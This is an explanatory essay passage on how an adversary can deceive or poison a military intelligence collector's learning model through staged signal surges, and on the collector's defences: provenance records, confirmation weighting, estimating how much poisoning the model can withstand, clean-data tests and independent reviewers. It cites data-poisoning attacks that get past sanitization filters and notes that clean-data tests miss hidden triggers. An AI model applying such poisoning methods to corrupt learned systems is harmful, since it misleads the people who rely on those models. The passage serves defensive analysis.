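Theory suggests that a deceiver who can see an opponent's responses can learn to manipulate that opponent by trial and error. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) showed that the deceiver can efficiently find the best false preferences to report without knowing the opponent's preferences. But he has to report one set of false preferences after another and see the opponent's response to each, and the opponent must think that each report comes from a different person. These conditions fit a person with many accounts on a shopping website much better than an army whose enemy knows whose radios it is hearing.

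Ahmadi and colleagues give a method for a deceiver who knows only that his opponent uses one of several learning rules. He needs to observe his gains each round and have a neutral action that clears the opponent's memory. The method guarantees half the best possible total, minus a loss of roughly the square root of the product of the number of rules, the memory length and the number of rounds. With 10 possible rules, a memory of 50 rounds and 1,000 rounds worth at most 1 point each, that loss is about 707 points. Half the best total is at most 500, so the method guarantees nothing in this case. Over 100,000 rounds the loss would be about 7 per cent of the maximum, but no army can stage that many surges.

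### What the collector can do

In the conditioning example, a collector that exposed the false network could use provenance records to remove all 40 staged surges and return to an estimate of 90 per cent. Without those records, its staff would have to sort through all 60 surges again or discard them all.

Independent confirmation can help before anyone has exposed the network. If the collector gives an unconfirmed surge a quarter of the weight of a confirmed one, and photographs confirm all 20 genuine surges but none of the staged ones, the estimate is 18 in 30, or 60 per cent. Discarding 30 staged surges would give the same estimate, but the staff would have to decide which ones were false. Photographs also miss genuine preparations that the enemy has hidden well, so a model that gives unconfirmed surges less weight will learn mainly from attackers who were careless about hiding theirs.

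Automatic filters that remove unusual examples are not enough. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents three attacks that can get past a broad range of them. The collector can instead estimate how much poisoning its model could withstand. The dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many harmless-looking examples an attacker would need to make a detector accept a real attack as normal. If the enemy could not stage nearly that many, the collector has less to worry about.

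The collector can also test the model on data that the deceiver never touched, such as traffic from before he knew that anyone was listening. In the conditioning example, attacks followed 90 per cent of the surges in the old traffic, but the poisoned model puts the chance at 30 per cent. The gap shows that something has changed but does not identify the cause, since the enemy may have started holding more exercises for its own reasons. Old data is also of little use for testing how the model handles new equipment and habits, and a test on clean data will miss a hidden trigger.

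Human reviewers can correct false labels once events have shown what a surge meant, but they are less useful if they depend on the sources that misled the model. Hershkovitz warns that people and models may reason from the same corrupted material, and recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when software gives plausible but unreliable answers. At least some reviewers should therefore work from separate sources and reach their own conclusions before they see the model's.

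### Why total distrust helps the deceiver

A collector that fears poisoning could stop using intercepts altogether. Gan and colleagues note that plans that don't depend on learning about the opponent are immune to this kind of manipulation but generally weaker. In their example of the two targets, a defender with accurate information loses 0.25 points. One who believes the attacker's lie loses 0.5, and so does one who ignores all evidence and guards both targets equally, so the attacker does as well by making the defender distrust everything as by deceiving it.

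In his article for the Lieber Institute, Conti argued that distrust could also slow an enemy down, because an enemy who doubts its targeting software might return to human decisions. As with Weiss's flawed chips, the deceiver could even benefit from being discovered if the discovery makes the collector reject genuine messages too.

The collector should ask whether acting on its warnings is still worthwhile. If responding to a real attack saves 10 points and responding to a false alarm loses 2, it breaks even when one warning in six is real. It should therefore keep responding even if four out of five warnings are false, unless a false alarm would draw its forces away from the site of a real attack.
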